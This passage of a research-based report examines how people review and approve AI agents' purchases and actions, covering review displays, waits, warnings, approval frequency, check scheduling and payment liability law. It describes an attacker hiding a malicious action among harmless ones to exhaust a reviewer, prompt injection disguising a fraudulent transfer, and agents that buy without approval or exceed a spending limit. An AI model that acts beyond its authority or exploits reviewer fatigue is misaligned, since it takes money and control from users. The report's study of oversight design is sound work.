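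That sentence would also be true of a proper summary, though, because the agent has to add up raw rows to make one. As a precaution, the software behind the display gives each new file the history of every file the agent read to make it. The reviewer therefore has to open the records to see whether the agent totaled the rows or copied them. "This file contains 214 separate invoice lines" would be harder to misunderstand.

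A single sentence also seems to be too little when a violation spans several files. For these violations, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with the log and 7 of 30 with the linked display.

The volunteers saw correct statements, but a real product would have to produce them itself. In a separate test without human reviewers, the software detected 107 of 120 violations, missed seven, and reported that it lacked the evidence to judge the other six. When the researchers stopped it from comparing actions with the user's own restriction, its detection rate for violations that built up over several steps fell from 86% to 38%, and its false alarms tripled. General warnings about sensitive actions evidently work much less well than checks against what the user actually said.

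Hossain and colleagues also let the software block actions without asking anyone. With one small AI model, this cut the harmful runs that did damage from 52 to 6 out of 120, while completed legitimate tasks fell only from 104 to 100. This test and the reviewers' test used different cases, so their results aren't directly comparable. But where software can reliably check a restriction, it makes sense to let it enforce the restriction and to ask people only about cases it can't settle.

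### Can a clearer display make people too sure of themselves?

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, whose study of a pizza order showed people trusting an agent's log, later designed a better display. It listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence for each. In a test, 12 employees of a technology company each judged eight finished tasks, four with the new display and four with the ordinary log. Half of the agent's answers were wrong.

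| | Ordinary log | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time when they caught an error | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence when they accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers whether they used the ordinary log or the new display. The small gain in accuracy came from two correct answers that people had rejected with the log, which makes it even less useful than it looks. So the new display helped people find errors faster, but it didn't help them find more, and they felt surer about the ones they missed.

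A column of green check marks probably caused this. The display put one beside each requirement the agent reported meeting, without verifying the report. If the agent mistakenly reported that it had checked the price for a Friday, the display showed a check mark for Friday. One participant said that it "just seems like it's 100% confident".

In an earlier experiment by the same team, people justified accepting wrong answers by saying that the agent's process looked reasonable, but an agent can follow sensible steps and still read the wrong price at the end. People correctly judged 39% of the wrong answers when they had a flowchart of the agent's steps, compared with 65% when they had a list of requirements and assumptions. This comparison is rough because the tasks were different.

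The linked display in the invoice study didn't have this effect. Reviewers' confidence matched their accuracy slightly better with the display than with the log. The display showed no verdict, and its statements came from a record of what the agent had done. But those statements were correct, so the study didn't test what happens when a clear, well-organized display is wrong. Hossain and colleagues say this should be tested next.

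Neither result is strong. The rise in confidence is based on 11 mistaken judgments with each display, and its 95% interval only just excludes zero. But designers lose little by leaving out the agent's own check marks. For the running shoes, "You asked for: women's 9. In the basket: men's 9" is much better than a check mark next to "Correct size".

### Waiting to think and waiting to intervene

A wait can give people time to think before they approve an action, or time to stop one already under way. Products tend to use the same timer for both, but the two uses need different designs.

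To give the person time to think, the software should lock the "Approve" button for a few seconds while they look at the request, but leave "Refuse" available. If the wait is meant to let someone intervene, the software should delay the action itself and keep "Stop" available from the start. This wait has to be longer, because five seconds might be enough to reread a price but not to reach a phone in a coat pocket. The UK's bank payment delays are clearly for intervention, since they give the bank time to investigate even if the customer doesn't reconsider.

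*A Design Space for Intelligent Agents in Mixed-Initiative Visual Analytics* (2025) describes three ways to delay an agent's action: for a fixed time, for a time the software calculates, or until someone acknowledges it. A fixed time is the simplest, but a calculated time would often give the user a better chance to intervene, because the software could wait longer when the user hasn't opened the notice.

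The two purposes of a wait also need different tests. If the wait is meant to let people intervene, researchers need to measure how many see the notice and manage to stop the action. To test whether it makes people think, they have to compare approval rates for good and bad requests. A wait that reduces both by the same amount has only made approving more annoying.

Short waits may not make most people think harder. Yan's participants already spent about eight seconds on each request, so a five-second lock would rarely have delayed them. It would mainly slow down people who click at once, who may need the delay most but can spend it looking at something else.

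### Disabled buttons and delayed links

The most useful experiments on locked buttons are old ones about software warnings. In *Your Attention Please* (2013), Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues paid people to review online games. The last site, which the researchers secretly ran, showed what looked like a Windows request to install software. The publisher was listed as either Microsoft or "Miicr0s0ft". In all, 2,277 people saw one of 12 versions.

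Some versions only drew attention to the publisher's name, while others also locked the install button until people had waited or done something. The lock took effect when someone moved the mouse toward the button, and people could always cancel. In another experiment, the researchers tested whether similar designs still worked after people had seen the same pop-up many times.

| Version | Installed the fake software | Installed the genuine software | Noticed a change after many repeats |
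|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request | 61% | 63% | 14% |
| Publisher in yellow on black | 39% | 65% | 15% |
| Moving highlight, no wait | 43% | 70% | Not tested |
| Moving highlight and five-second wait | 31% | 60% | 59% |
| Retyping the publisher's name | 32% | 60% | 73% |

With the ordinary request, people were about as likely to install the fake software as the genuine software. The highlight and the wait together halved fake installations. The highlight alone accounted for most of that drop, and it didn't reduce genuine installations. Adding the wait lowered fake installations by another 11 percentage points and genuine ones by 10, which doesn't suggest that it made people better at telling the two apart. Each group had only about 90 people, so differences of this size could be due to chance.

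In a second experiment with similar results, an online game asked for permission either to store a cookie, which was harmless, or to access every file on the computer. Doubling the wait from five to ten seconds lowered approval of both requests, from 27% to 19% for the dangerous one and from 36% to 24% for the harmless one. Each group had only about 35 people. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues concluded that the extra five seconds didn't appear to be valuable.

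The results after many repeats are more encouraging. People spent up to five minutes dismissing identical pop-ups as fast as they could. Halfway through, a line of text that had only shown a count of their clicks changed to an instruction to press "No" to finish early. The first time, 14% of people with the ordinary pop-up did so, compared with 59% of those with the highlight and wait. A wait can evidently interrupt automatic clicking, at least when something also draws attention to the right text. The researchers acknowledge that people who were tired of waiting may also have been keener to finish early.

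In a follow-up, *Harder to Ignore?*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues added people who had seen only a few pop-ups. Without any aid, heavy repetition cut the share who responded to the change to about a third. It also weakened some of the aids. The two that stayed effective made people interact with the changed text itself.

In a larger study, *Restricting the Link*, Petelka, Berens and colleagues gave 1,320 people an inbox with 15 emails and asked them to check whether the links worked. Three emails appeared to come from well-known companies but contained phishing links to addresses that didn't belong to those companies. One safe email wrongly triggered a warning. Some warnings disabled the link for two to five seconds. Others made people click the full address inside the warning instead of the link in the email.

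People clicked on 87.5% of the phishing links when they saw no warning and 43.9% when they did. When the warning included a delay, they clicked on 42.2% of the links, compared with 50.5% when it didn't. People who had to click inside the warning clicked on 38.5% of the links, compared with 49.2% for those who didn't have to. The length of the delay made no reliable difference in the main comparison, though a further analysis suggested a slight advantage for five seconds.

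People whose warnings had a delay clicked on 41.4% of the safe links with a warning, almost the same rate as for phishing links. People who had to click inside the warning clicked on only 32.8%. They seem to have responded to the warning without judging the address. Delays also added only about a quarter of a second to the average time people spent pointing at a phishing link.

People may have clicked on suspicious links more often in the experiment than they normally would, since 59% said being in a research study made them feel safe. The phishing links also led to real company websites, which taught some participants to distrust the warnings.

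More worryingly, two of Petelka and colleagues' participants wrongly thought the software was checking the link during the delay, so a link that became clickable had to be safe. An assistant that locks "Approve" for five seconds could give the same impression, especially if it shows a spinning circle. Showing "Please check the amount" instead would be safer.

### Does waiting before AI advice help?

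Another kind of wait comes before people see the AI's suggestion. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in each meal and replace it. A simulated AI gave correct advice three times out of four.

Some people saw the AI's advice at once. Others had to click to see it, make their own choice first, or wait 30 seconds while the screen showed "AI is processing the image". When the advice was wrong, people who saw it at once followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% in the three slower versions combined. The slower versions didn't reduce overall accuracy across the meals.

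This is good evidence for the three designs as a group, but not for waiting alone. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between the three, which doesn't prove that they work equally well. When the AI's advice was wrong, people also did worse with each of the three designs than with no AI. They found the right ingredient in 49% of those meals without advice, 27% with the three designs and 8% with immediate advice.

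People in the experiment could also form their own answer before seeing the AI's, which an approval request usually doesn't allow. When a shopper is waiting for a locked "Buy" button, the agent's basket is already on the screen. The wait gives the shopper more time to look at the basket, but no chance to decide what should be in it before seeing the agent's choices.

In *Who Thinks First?*, Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effect of waiting from the effect of doing some of the work first. They had 398 people write a short essay. One group could ask an AI to write text for them only after stating a position and an argument of their own. Another group got the same access after a timed wait, with wait times copied from people in the first group.

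Many people in the timer group didn't use the wait to get started. Of the 60 who gained access before finishing, 38 hadn't yet written both a position and an argument, and 16 had written nothing.

Everyone then checked eight AI-written passages for errors. The people who had to work first finished faster, averaging 17.4 minutes compared with 20.3 for the timer group, but the two groups' accuracy did not differ significantly. The comparison is imperfect because Su and colleagues recruited the timer group separately, and a fault kept 14 of its members from getting their scheduled access. The experiment is also about writing, and a similar test in which people approve an agent's purchases would be much more useful.

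Other research suggests that people rarely see a delay as time for them to reflect. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (April 2026) sorted 140 comments about slow AI answers. In 43 of them, people took the delay as a sign that the AI was thinking. Only five described using the time to reflect or plan. If users of a shopping assistant react the same way, a forced wait could make them trust the basket more.

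In *Worth the Wait?* (2026), users did not value AI answers more for taking longer, and long waits made them less likely to keep asking questions. A shopper tired of waiting might skip the question that would have revealed a mistake.

### Would typing the amount work better?

A forced wait requires no action from people. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) looked at 73 ways of slowing people down and found that most restricted access, changed what the system displayed or asked the user to contribute something. The experiments with pop-ups support asking for a contribution, provided it involves the detail that matters.

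The strictest version requires typing. In the 2013 experiments, people had to retype the publisher's name and could not paste it. This worked best after many repeats, with 73% noticing the change at once. Nobody in those experiments typed an amount of money, so a box that says "Type 112 to pay $112" is a reasonable idea but has no direct evidence behind it.

Making people retype a name gets them to read it but doesn't ensure that they refuse. Of the 96 people who saw the fake publisher and had to type its name to continue, 31 installed the software. Afterwards, 23 of those 31 could pick out the misspelled name from a list. In earlier trials, people who had noticed the misspelling often said they felt safe because they had antivirus software. Someone paying a suspicious invoice might similarly assume the bank would stop a bad payment.

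Typing an amount also helps people catch errors only in the amount. They might notice that an invoice for £900 should have been £90, but not that the shoes are the wrong size. It would probably be more useful to have them type the payee's name for a transfer to somebody new, or the quantity for the drive-through order of 18,000 cups of water.

It might be better to ask the buyer to estimate the total before showing it. If the buyer types "about 60" and the basket comes to $112, the software can point out the gap. As in the experiment with meals, people decide first, and they can't get through the step by copying digits. This approach needs testing, and it would be tedious for a weekly grocery order and pointless when the buyer has no idea what something should cost.

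Any kind of typing should be reserved for rare, serious requests, because it was the slowest design in the 2013 experiments and it put people off. When the online game asked for access to all files, retyping cut approvals from 51% to 7%, but it also cut approvals of the harmless cookie from 57% to 23%. Each typing group had only about 30 people, so the exact figures are uncertain, but a shop is unlikely to accept losing half its genuine orders.

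*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) suggests that people approving a risky software change should have to name the failure they expect or give a reason tied to the evidence, because anyone can tick a box saying they reviewed it. These are proposals rather than test results. For a shopper, "Why are you paying this person?" could be a good question before a large transfer, but most people would soon learn to type a meaningless answer.

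### Making rare requests look different

People stop noticing things that always look the same, so changing the appearance of a request might bring their attention back. Anthony Vance, Bonnie Anderson and Jeff Jenkins tested this with security warnings in two experiments. The first was a five-day laboratory experiment that tracked people's eyes and brain activity, and the second ran for three weeks on people's own devices. According to Campus Technology's *Research* (2018), participants in the second experiment installed and evaluated three apps a day for 15 days, and each app displayed a warning about the permissions it requested. Some were outrageous, such as permission to sell the user's web-browsing data.

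Hollingshead (2018) reports that slight changes to how warnings looked led people to notice and heed them 20 percent more of the time. The gain is worthwhile because the change takes the user no extra time. But it doesn't show people what is wrong with a request, so it works best alongside a clear statement of the action.

An assistant could go further and reserve a special design for rare requests, such as a payment to a new person. Vance and colleagues tested something slightly different, varying the look of a warning that people saw every day. In the 2013 experiments, yellow-on-black text worked well the first time, but once people had seen it repeatedly, it did no better than the ordinary pop-up. A special design would therefore have to stay rare, so the assistant couldn't also use it for offers and software updates.

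Ordinary software, rather than the AI, needs to choose the design of the confirmation request, as with AP2's trusted surface. Otherwise, a prompt injection could make a transfer to a criminal look like the usual grocery order.

### Asking at a calmer moment

Timing may matter as much as appearance. In research on computer security messages, people disregarded a message about 80% of the time when it interrupted them while they were typing, watching a video, transferring information or about to close a window. They disregarded it 36% of the time when it appeared at a moment that demanded less attention. This 44-point difference is about as large as the difference between the ordinary pop-up and the highlight with a wait after many repeats, although the experiments measured different things.

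*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites research in which time pressure made people's mistakes from trusting automation more severe, but not more frequent. It says this finding may not apply to software review, but still recommends protecting important checks from time pressure.

A shopping assistant could fairly easily hold its request until the user is able to read it. If the groceries are for tomorrow, it can wait until the user has finished a call or got off the train before showing the basket. It could also let the user choose a time, such as after dinner. This still adds a delay, but the user doesn't have to spend it staring at a locked button.

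Nobody seems to have tested holding an agent's purchase requests until the user is free to check them. Some requests can't wait, since a restaurant won't stay on the line until the user gets off the train, and a discount may expire. The assistant also has to judge when someone is free, which could mean monitoring their calendar, location or typing. For many people, reviewing requests at a fixed time in the evening would be better than that much monitoring.

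## How often should an assistant ask?

An approval request is worth making if the mistakes it prevents would cost more than the request does. For a single action, this depends on six quantities:

- *p*, the chance that the action is wrong
- *L*, the loss if a wrong action goes ahead
- *d*, the chance that the person catches the mistake when asked
- *c*, the cost of the interruption
- *f*, the chance that the person refuses a sound action
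- *r*, the cost of that refusal

A request prevents a loss only when the action is wrong and the person notices, so on average it saves *p* × *d* × *L*. The interruption costs *c* every time, and mistaken refusals add (1 − *p*) × *f* × *r*. Asking pays when:

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *r*

Suppose an assistant gets 2% of its orders wrong. Let *d* be 0.6 and *f* be 0.06, close to the rates in Yan's experiment when people answered every request. They took eight seconds per request, which is worth 4 cents at $18 an hour. Suppose also that a mistaken refusal costs $2, for the trouble of ordering again. All of these numbers are illustrative, and the 2% and the $2 are guesses.

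| | $60 order | $5 order |
|---|---|---|
| Average saving from asking | $0.72 | $0.06 |
| Average cost of asking | $0.16 | $0.16 |
| Worth a request? | Yes | No |

The break-even loss is about $13. Mistaken refusals account for 12 cents of the 16-cent cost, so a company that counted only its customers' time would miss most of it.

*L* can be higher or lower than the price. A $5 order for allergy medicine could easily merit a request, because the wrong medicine could do more than $5 of harm. An undo window lowers *L*. If there is an 80% chance that the buyer would notice the mistake and cancel for free, the expected loss falls from $60 to $12, just below the break-even point.

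The cost of an interruption also varies. If an interruption costs 50 cents because the user is in a meeting, the break-even loss rises to about $51.

Decision theorists call this kind of comparison the value of information, an idea that *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces back to 1956. Dong, Hu and colleagues applied the idea to agents' clarifying questions in *Value of Information* (2026). Their software simulates the likely answers to a question, estimates how much each would improve the agent's choice, and asks only if the average improvement outweighs the burden of asking. A question has no value if the agent would do the same thing whatever the answer. In tests that included flight booking and shopping, this method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

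Approval requests are harder to time this way, because they also have to catch mistakes that the agent hasn't detected. An agent that has misread an instruction will probably underestimate *p* as well, and so skip the request when approval is most needed.

### When does one more request stop paying?

The calculation so far treats *d* as fixed. If people pay less attention as requests multiply, the break-even loss rises quickly.

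| Chance of catching a mistake (*d*) | Smallest loss worth a request |
|---|---|
| 60% | $13 |
| 30% | $26 |
| 17% | $46 |
| 5% | $158 |

The last two rates are roughly what Anthropic's testers achieved with dangerous commands, early in a session and after 50 or more requests. People may do better with grocery orders than with code. But at 5%, asking about the $60 order would cost more than it saves.

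An unnecessary request can also make necessary ones less effective. If asking about the $5 order lowers *d* from 60% to 59% for the next ten $60 orders, that costs another 12 cents on average, three times as much as the interruption.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this effect with 125 actions by a coding agent. In one version, the reviewer caught every dangerous action in the first 25 requests, then became 2 percentage points less reliable with each further request, down to 20%. When the software sent every action to the reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. The best policy sent 64% of the actions to the reviewer and let 42% of the dangerous ones through.

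No people took part in the simulation, and Turan chose the rate at which the reviewer tires, so the results don't measure how many requests a real person can handle. They do show that if attention declines in roughly this way, asking about everything can be less safe than asking selectively.

An attacker could exploit this too. Turan simulated someone hiding a malicious action behind 50 harmless ones. When the software sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, the malicious one got through 40% of the time. When it sent 26%, the reviewer was still fresh and caught the malicious action. An attacker with enough harmless actions would eventually tire that reviewer too.

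### Where should the checks go in a long errand?

When an errand has many steps, an early mistake can spoil everything after it. If the assistant picks the wrong delivery date, it may then choose the wrong shop and fill a basket with things that shop can't deliver in time. A user who checks only at the end finds the mistake late, but one who has to check every step has little reason to delegate. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) quotes one person as saying that if every step needed checking, "I'd rather do it myself".

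Zhou and colleagues watched eight people supervise AI agents and saw the same four stages again and again:

1. Confirmation: the person looks at the result to see whether it is right.
2. Diagnosis: if it isn't, they go back through the steps to find the first mistake.
3. Correction: they tell the agent what to change.
4. Redoing: the agent repeats the work from that step onward.

The researchers turned this pattern into a model that chooses when to check. Suppose the user has confirmed everything up to step *i* and the next check comes after step *j*. Let *B*(*k*) be the lowest expected time needed to finish once step *k* is known to be right. The expected time is then:

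*T*(*i*, *j*) = confirmation time + P(no mistake) × *B*(*j*) + Σ P(first mistake at *m*) × [diagnosis + correction + redoing + *B*(*m* − 1)]

The sum covers every step *m* from *i* + 1 to *j* where the first mistake could have happened. Diagnosis covers steps *i* + 1 to *m*, and redoing covers steps *m* to *j*. The last term accounts for the fact that the agent may get a step wrong again, so only the work before *m* counts as settled. Since *B* depends on later values of *T*, the software starts at the end of the errand and works backward, choosing the best next check for each possible position.

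Zhou and colleagues give an example with five steps, whose chances of success are 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85. Confirming a result, inspecting one step and redoing one step each take one unit of time. If nothing goes wrong, the best plan is to check after step 2 and again after step 5. The recursion gives these totals for checking and repairs, leaving out the time it takes to explain each correction:

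| When the user checks | Expected time |
|---|---|
| After every step | 9.0 units |
| After steps 2 and 5, adjusted if there is a mistake | 7.5 units |
| Only at the end | 9.7 units |

The first two steps are the least reliable, with only a 49% chance that both are right. A check after step 2 keeps the agent from building three more steps on a mistake. The last three steps have a 65% chance of all being right, so it makes sense to let the agent finish them. If the first check shows step 1 was right but step 2 was wrong, the agent redoes step 2 and the next check moves to the end of step 3.

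### Does checking partway through help real people?

To test the model, Zhou and colleagues had 48 people supervise a simulated agent as it shopped, edited images and played a cooking video game. The tasks had 8 to 16 steps. Each person did all three kinds of task twice, once with checks scheduled by the model and once with a single check at the end.

Scheduled intermediate checks reduced the average time from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds (13.54%). The time for shopping fell the most, by 17%. Each confirmation took 38% less time on average, since people had fewer steps to review at once. Of the 48 participants, 39 (81%) preferred the intermediate checks and seven preferred checking at the end.

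The scheduled checks helped mainly when the mistake came early, cutting task time by about 29%. They saved about 2% when it came in the middle and made the task 4.5% slower when it came late.

Every run in the main comparison contained a mistake, so the 13.54% doesn't apply to errands that go smoothly, where an extra check only takes time. The researchers also assumed an 87.5% success rate for each shopping step, based on earlier systems. At that rate, an eight-step errand would go entirely right only about a third of the time. Many current agents are more reliable, so they should need fewer checks. The experiment didn't test a simple alternative, such as one check halfway through, so it shows that intermediate checks helped but not that people need the model to place them.

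### Payments and doors need a loss term

The model's main limit is that it minimizes time and assumes the agent can redo any mistake. This is reasonable for cropping a photograph, but redoing a payment that went to the wrong person means paying twice, and relocking a door doesn't undo what happened while it was unlocked.

The problem gets worse as agents become more reliable. Under the model, a 16-step task in which each step succeeds 99% of the time gets a single check at the end, even though there is a 15% chance of at least one mistake. If one of the steps is a bank transfer, the user would see the mistake only after the money had gone.

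The schedule therefore needs to include a loss for each irreversible step, equal to *L* times the chance that a mistake has gone undetected up to that point. Suppose step 4 of the earlier example is an irreversible $60 payment. Even if the first two steps are right, there is a 23.5% chance that step 3 or step 4 is wrong, so the expected loss is $14.10. Asking just before the payment, with *d* at 0.6, would prevent $8.46 of that loss on average.

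The agent has to ask for confirmation after filling in the payment but before sending it. Step 4 does both, so a check after step 3 would miss a wrong amount entered in step 4, and a check after step 4 would be too late.

The researchers also assume in their model that people recognize a mistake whenever they check, but in their early study, participants failed to identify an existing mistake in 5 of 40 trials. Accounting for missed mistakes would probably change the schedule, because a check is less useful if it catches only 60% of them.

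Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions could include money and risk, and could require checks before high-stakes actions no matter how accurate the agent is. For a shopping assistant, the simplest approach would be to always ask for confirmation before paying and use the model to decide when else to ask.

### Spending limits, caps and batches

A spending limit is the easiest way to ask less, and the inequality gives a rough idea of where to set it. With the earlier numbers, the assistant would ask only about purchases above about $13. But the limit depends heavily on *p*. If the assistant gets only 0.5% of regular grocery orders wrong, the break-even loss is about $53. If it gets 10% of orders from an unfamiliar shop wrong, the break-even loss is about $2.50. With a single limit for all shopping, the assistant would therefore ask too often about regular groceries and too rarely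 about orders from unfamiliar shops.

Yan, whose participants did poorly with broad standing rules, suggests narrower ones. If a user keeps approving messages to the same recipient, for example, the assistant could offer to allow that recipient from then on. This would work for payments too, as long as the rule limits both the amount of each payment and the weekly or monthly total. Without a limit on the total, the assistant could place twenty $12 orders, spending $240, without asking the user.

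A long run of approvals may be weak evidence of what the user wants. Salerno and colleagues warn that it can reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep working. Before offering a permanent rule, the assistant should show the user what they have been approving, preferably with the total spent.

Some assistants could simply have a limit on how many questions they ask. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on customer service and shopping tasks for simulated users. With no limit, the models asked an average of 2.8 questions per task. Caps of one to three questions reduced a measure of the user's effort by 36–73%, while the models kept 86–94% of their task score. A version of Dong and colleagues' method didn't reduce the effort at all in this test, so a crude cap may be more dependable than asking an agent to judge the value of each question.

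The agents also wasted some questions on things the user had already told them or that they could have looked up. Checking each question against a record of the user's earlier answers cut the remaining effort by another 13%. The users were software, though, so they couldn't get tired or annoyed.

Zhang and colleagues exempted mandatory confirmations from the cap on questions, and a shopping assistant would need the same exemption. Otherwise it could reach the cap by asking about the color of a pair of shoes and then buy them without confirmation.

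Batching reduces interruptions by putting several decisions into one request. Suppose half of the 4-cent cost comes from being interrupted and half from reading. Ten separate requests then cost 40 cents, while one batch of ten costs 22 cents. If the items are $60 orders, a drop in *d* of 1.5 percentage points cancels the 18-cent saving, while for $5 orders it takes a drop of 18 points. Batching therefore suits small purchases, where skimming does little harm.

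Batching might also help people concentrate, since they would face fewer requests. None of the studies described here tested this with purchases. In Zhang and colleagues' test, the AI model that rated questions for ease of reading was told to prefer a single question to several bundled together. That instruction is sensible, but it isn't evidence of how people would respond.

Some coding agents let one approval cover many later actions. Wang and colleagues note that Devin asks users to approve a plan instead of each step, and that Copilot CLI can extend an approval to the whole session. For shopping, a plan such as "groceries, a birthday present and the plumber" is too vague to authorize three payments. An evening list with the shop, item and price of each order would be much better, provided the user can refuse one order without refusing all of them. A payment to somebody new should have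 its own request so that the user doesn't overlook it.

Waiting until the evening to ask also has drawbacks, particularly when several agents depend on the same person. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models this as a queue in which each question delays the others. An agent with other work can benefit from asking early, because it can keep working until the answer comes and withdraw the question if it finds the answer first. In simulations, a policy that accounted for how pairs of tasks delay each other cut total costs by an average of 18–31% compared with three standard rules.

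In the model, the person's answers are always right, so it covers delay but not inattention. Real queues may produce both. Among the code reviewers studied by Yu and colleagues, the median wait for a review rose from 3.9 hours in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 13.5 hours in the later half, and approvals also rose.

### Could the software predict the answer?

An assistant could also learn from a person's past answers and stop asking when it can predict the next one. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, tested this for sharing personal data. They gave about 200 people hypothetical situations, such as an agent asking for a passport number to book a flight. Participants could allow or refuse each request, once or permanently.

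The researchers then combined two kinds of prediction. One came from a language model that used the person's earlier answers and details such as age and attitude to privacy. The other came from a system that used the decisions of people with similar answers. The combination predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly. Accuracy rose to 94.4% when only the most confident predictions were counted, but these covered just 26% of the requests, so the user would still have to answer the other 74%.

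The 85.1% is less impressive than it sounds because people had allowed 69% of the requests in the test data, so software that allowed every request would have been right that often. The test also left out every answer in which people wanted to be asked again. Those made up more than half of the answers on average and are presumably the hardest to predict.

Accuracy also varied between people, averaging 98% for the easiest fifth of users to predict and 70% for the hardest fifth. It was only 59% for details of payment methods, mostly because the software refused to share details that people would have shared, which is annoying but fairly safe.

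Sharing a card number isn't the same as approving a payment, so these rates may not carry over, but they give a rough idea of how many unwanted payments could get through. Suppose an assistant proposes 1,000 payments, and the user would rightly refuse 50 of them. The software approves a payment when it predicts the user would say yes, and asks the user otherwise. In the study, it wrongly allowed 15.2% of the requests that people had refused and correctly allowed 85.2% of those they had accepted. At those rates, it would approve about 817 payments without asking, including seven or eight that the user would have refused.

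| Size of each payment | Value of the interruptions avoided | Loss from unwanted payments |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | $33 | $38 |
| $60 | $33 | $456 |

For $5 payments, the losses and the saving roughly balance, but for $60 payments the losses are about 14 times the saving. Using only confident predictions would reduce the errors, but about 15 of the 259 automatic answers would still be wrong. Wu and colleagues don't report how many of the confident errors were wrongful approvals, which a payment company would need to know.

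Even a perfect prediction of a person's decision would only reproduce their judgment, including their mistakes. When participants in the study mistakenly thought the agent needed a piece of data, they agreed to share it 78% of the time. Software trained on approvals from tired users would learn to approve more requests in the same way, and would remove the small chance that the user would check one properly.

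For payments, acting on predicted refusals would be safer than acting on predicted approvals. If the software predicts that the user will reject a $60 order, it can remove that order from the evening batch and show it separately, with the reason it looks unusual. If the prediction is wrong, the user loses a few seconds.

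## Who bears the loss when an approved action turns out wrong?

When a wrong order gets past every check, the buyer, the shop, the bank and the company behind the assistant can each argue that someone else should pay. No law in force in the US, EU or UK deals specifically with purchases by AI agents, according to Chargeflow's *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026). Chargeflow has an interest in the outcome because it helps shops fight disputed card charges. But the law professor Christoph Busch finds a similar gap in *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection* (2026), which concludes that existing EU rules give little guidance on how to divide the loss between consumer, agent provider and shop.

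Three versions of the running-shoe purchase show how the current rules would probably apply. In the first, the buyer is shown the exact pair and price, approves without reading, and gets the wrong size. In the second, the buyer signs a $120 limit and the agent spends $140. In the third, the buyer asks only for a price comparison and the agent buys a pair anyway.

| Who probably pays at first? | US debit card | US credit card | EU or UK payment |
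|---|---|---|---|
| Approved without reading | Buyer | Buyer | Buyer, who can often return the shoes |
| Agent exceeded the signed limit | Probably the buyer | Unsettled | Probably the bank, but untested |
| Agent bought with no approval | Depends on the access the buyer gave the agent | Unsettled | Probably the bank, unless the buyer was grossly negligent |

### Why might a signed limit not help with a debit card?

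Regulation E, the US rule for debit cards and other electronic transfers from bank accounts, limits what consumers lose to unauthorized transfers. The limit is generally $50 if they report the problem within two business days and $500 if they report it later. Someone who waits more than 60 days after the bank statement to report it can lose much more.

But the transfer has to count as unauthorized. *12 C.F.R. Part 205*, an older version of the rule, requires that someone other than the consumer started it "without actual authority" and that the consumer received no benefit. Transfers by someone the consumer gave the card or code to don't count, unless the consumer has told the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers.

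The official commentary applies this to relatives and co-workers who exceed their authority. A parent who lends a teenager a debit card to buy $120 shoes is therefore liable for the full amount if the teenager spends $140. If the law treats an AI agent like the teenager, the signed limit doesn't protect the buyer against the bank.

Lawyers disagree about whether Regulation E leaves users to bear the loss when they have given an AI agent their credentials. Mondaq's *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a legal alert, calls the question "largely settled" against users who hand over their credentials, whether to a human or an AI. Chargeflow cites a law firm and a bankers' association that both consider it open, and found no guidance on AI agents from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which oversees the rule. Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organization, which includes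 the company that runs the AI agent but not the software itself.

Mondaq is probably right about an agent that holds the buyer's actual card number. A token capped at $120 is different, because the buyer never gave the agent the means to spend $140. If a $140 payment goes through anyway, the companies responsible for the limit failed to enforce it, and it is hard to see why the buyer should bear the loss.

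The third case depends on similar details. Operator bought eggs for Geoffrey Fowler, who had asked it only to find a price, and it had his logins for grocery services. According to the CFPB, Regulation E covers a "card, code, or other means of access to a consumer's account". A bank could argue that a shop login with a saved card fits, and a customer could reply that the login opens only the shop's account.

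Keeping the goods can also weaken a consumer's claim. Dickinson Bradshaw (2026), a US law firm, points out that consumers would have to show they received no benefit from the purchase. Someone who eats the eggs will struggle to show this, so it is safer to leave an unwanted purchase unused and offer to return it. The firm also asks whether a company might have fraudulently induced a customer to hand over payment details by implying that its agent wouldn't buy 260 units of an item. An ordinary malfunction probably isn't fraud, though a company that knew about the problem and hid it would be in a weaker position.

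A company that issues its own payment credential for its AI assistant might also have to investigate customers' complaints itself, as a bank would. Under Regulation E, a company can count as a financial institution if it issues an access device and agrees to provide transfer services, according to the CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs*.

### Credit cards and Visa's new rule

In the US, Regulation Z generally limits a credit cardholder's liability for unauthorized use to $50. The limit does not apply if the person using the card had actual, implied or apparent authority. Apparent authority exists when the cardholder's conduct leads someone else to reasonably believe that this person may act for the cardholder.

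An agent logged in to the buyer's account with a valid token looks authorized, but a shop that has read the buyer's $120 limit can't reasonably believe the agent may spend $140. Signed limits could therefore help more with a credit card than with a debit card. However, AP2 may hide the buyer's price limit from the shop for privacy, and the shop could then truthfully say it didn't know the limit.

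Credit card customers can also dispute goods that a shop failed to deliver as agreed. They normally have 60 days from the first statement showing the charge, and the card issuer has up to 90 days to resolve the dispute. This helps if the shop sent the wrong shoes, but not if the agent ordered the wrong shoes, because the shop then delivered what was agreed.

Visa's rules of October 24, 2026, state that cardholders are responsible for any actions an agent payment provider takes. The rules also require the provider to use only criteria that the cardholder has set, but under them the cardholder is responsible even if the provider violates this requirement. Visa's rules bind its member banks and can't remove a customer's legal protections. Still, a bank may cite the new rule when it rejects a complaint, and many customers won't know that they can dispute the decision.

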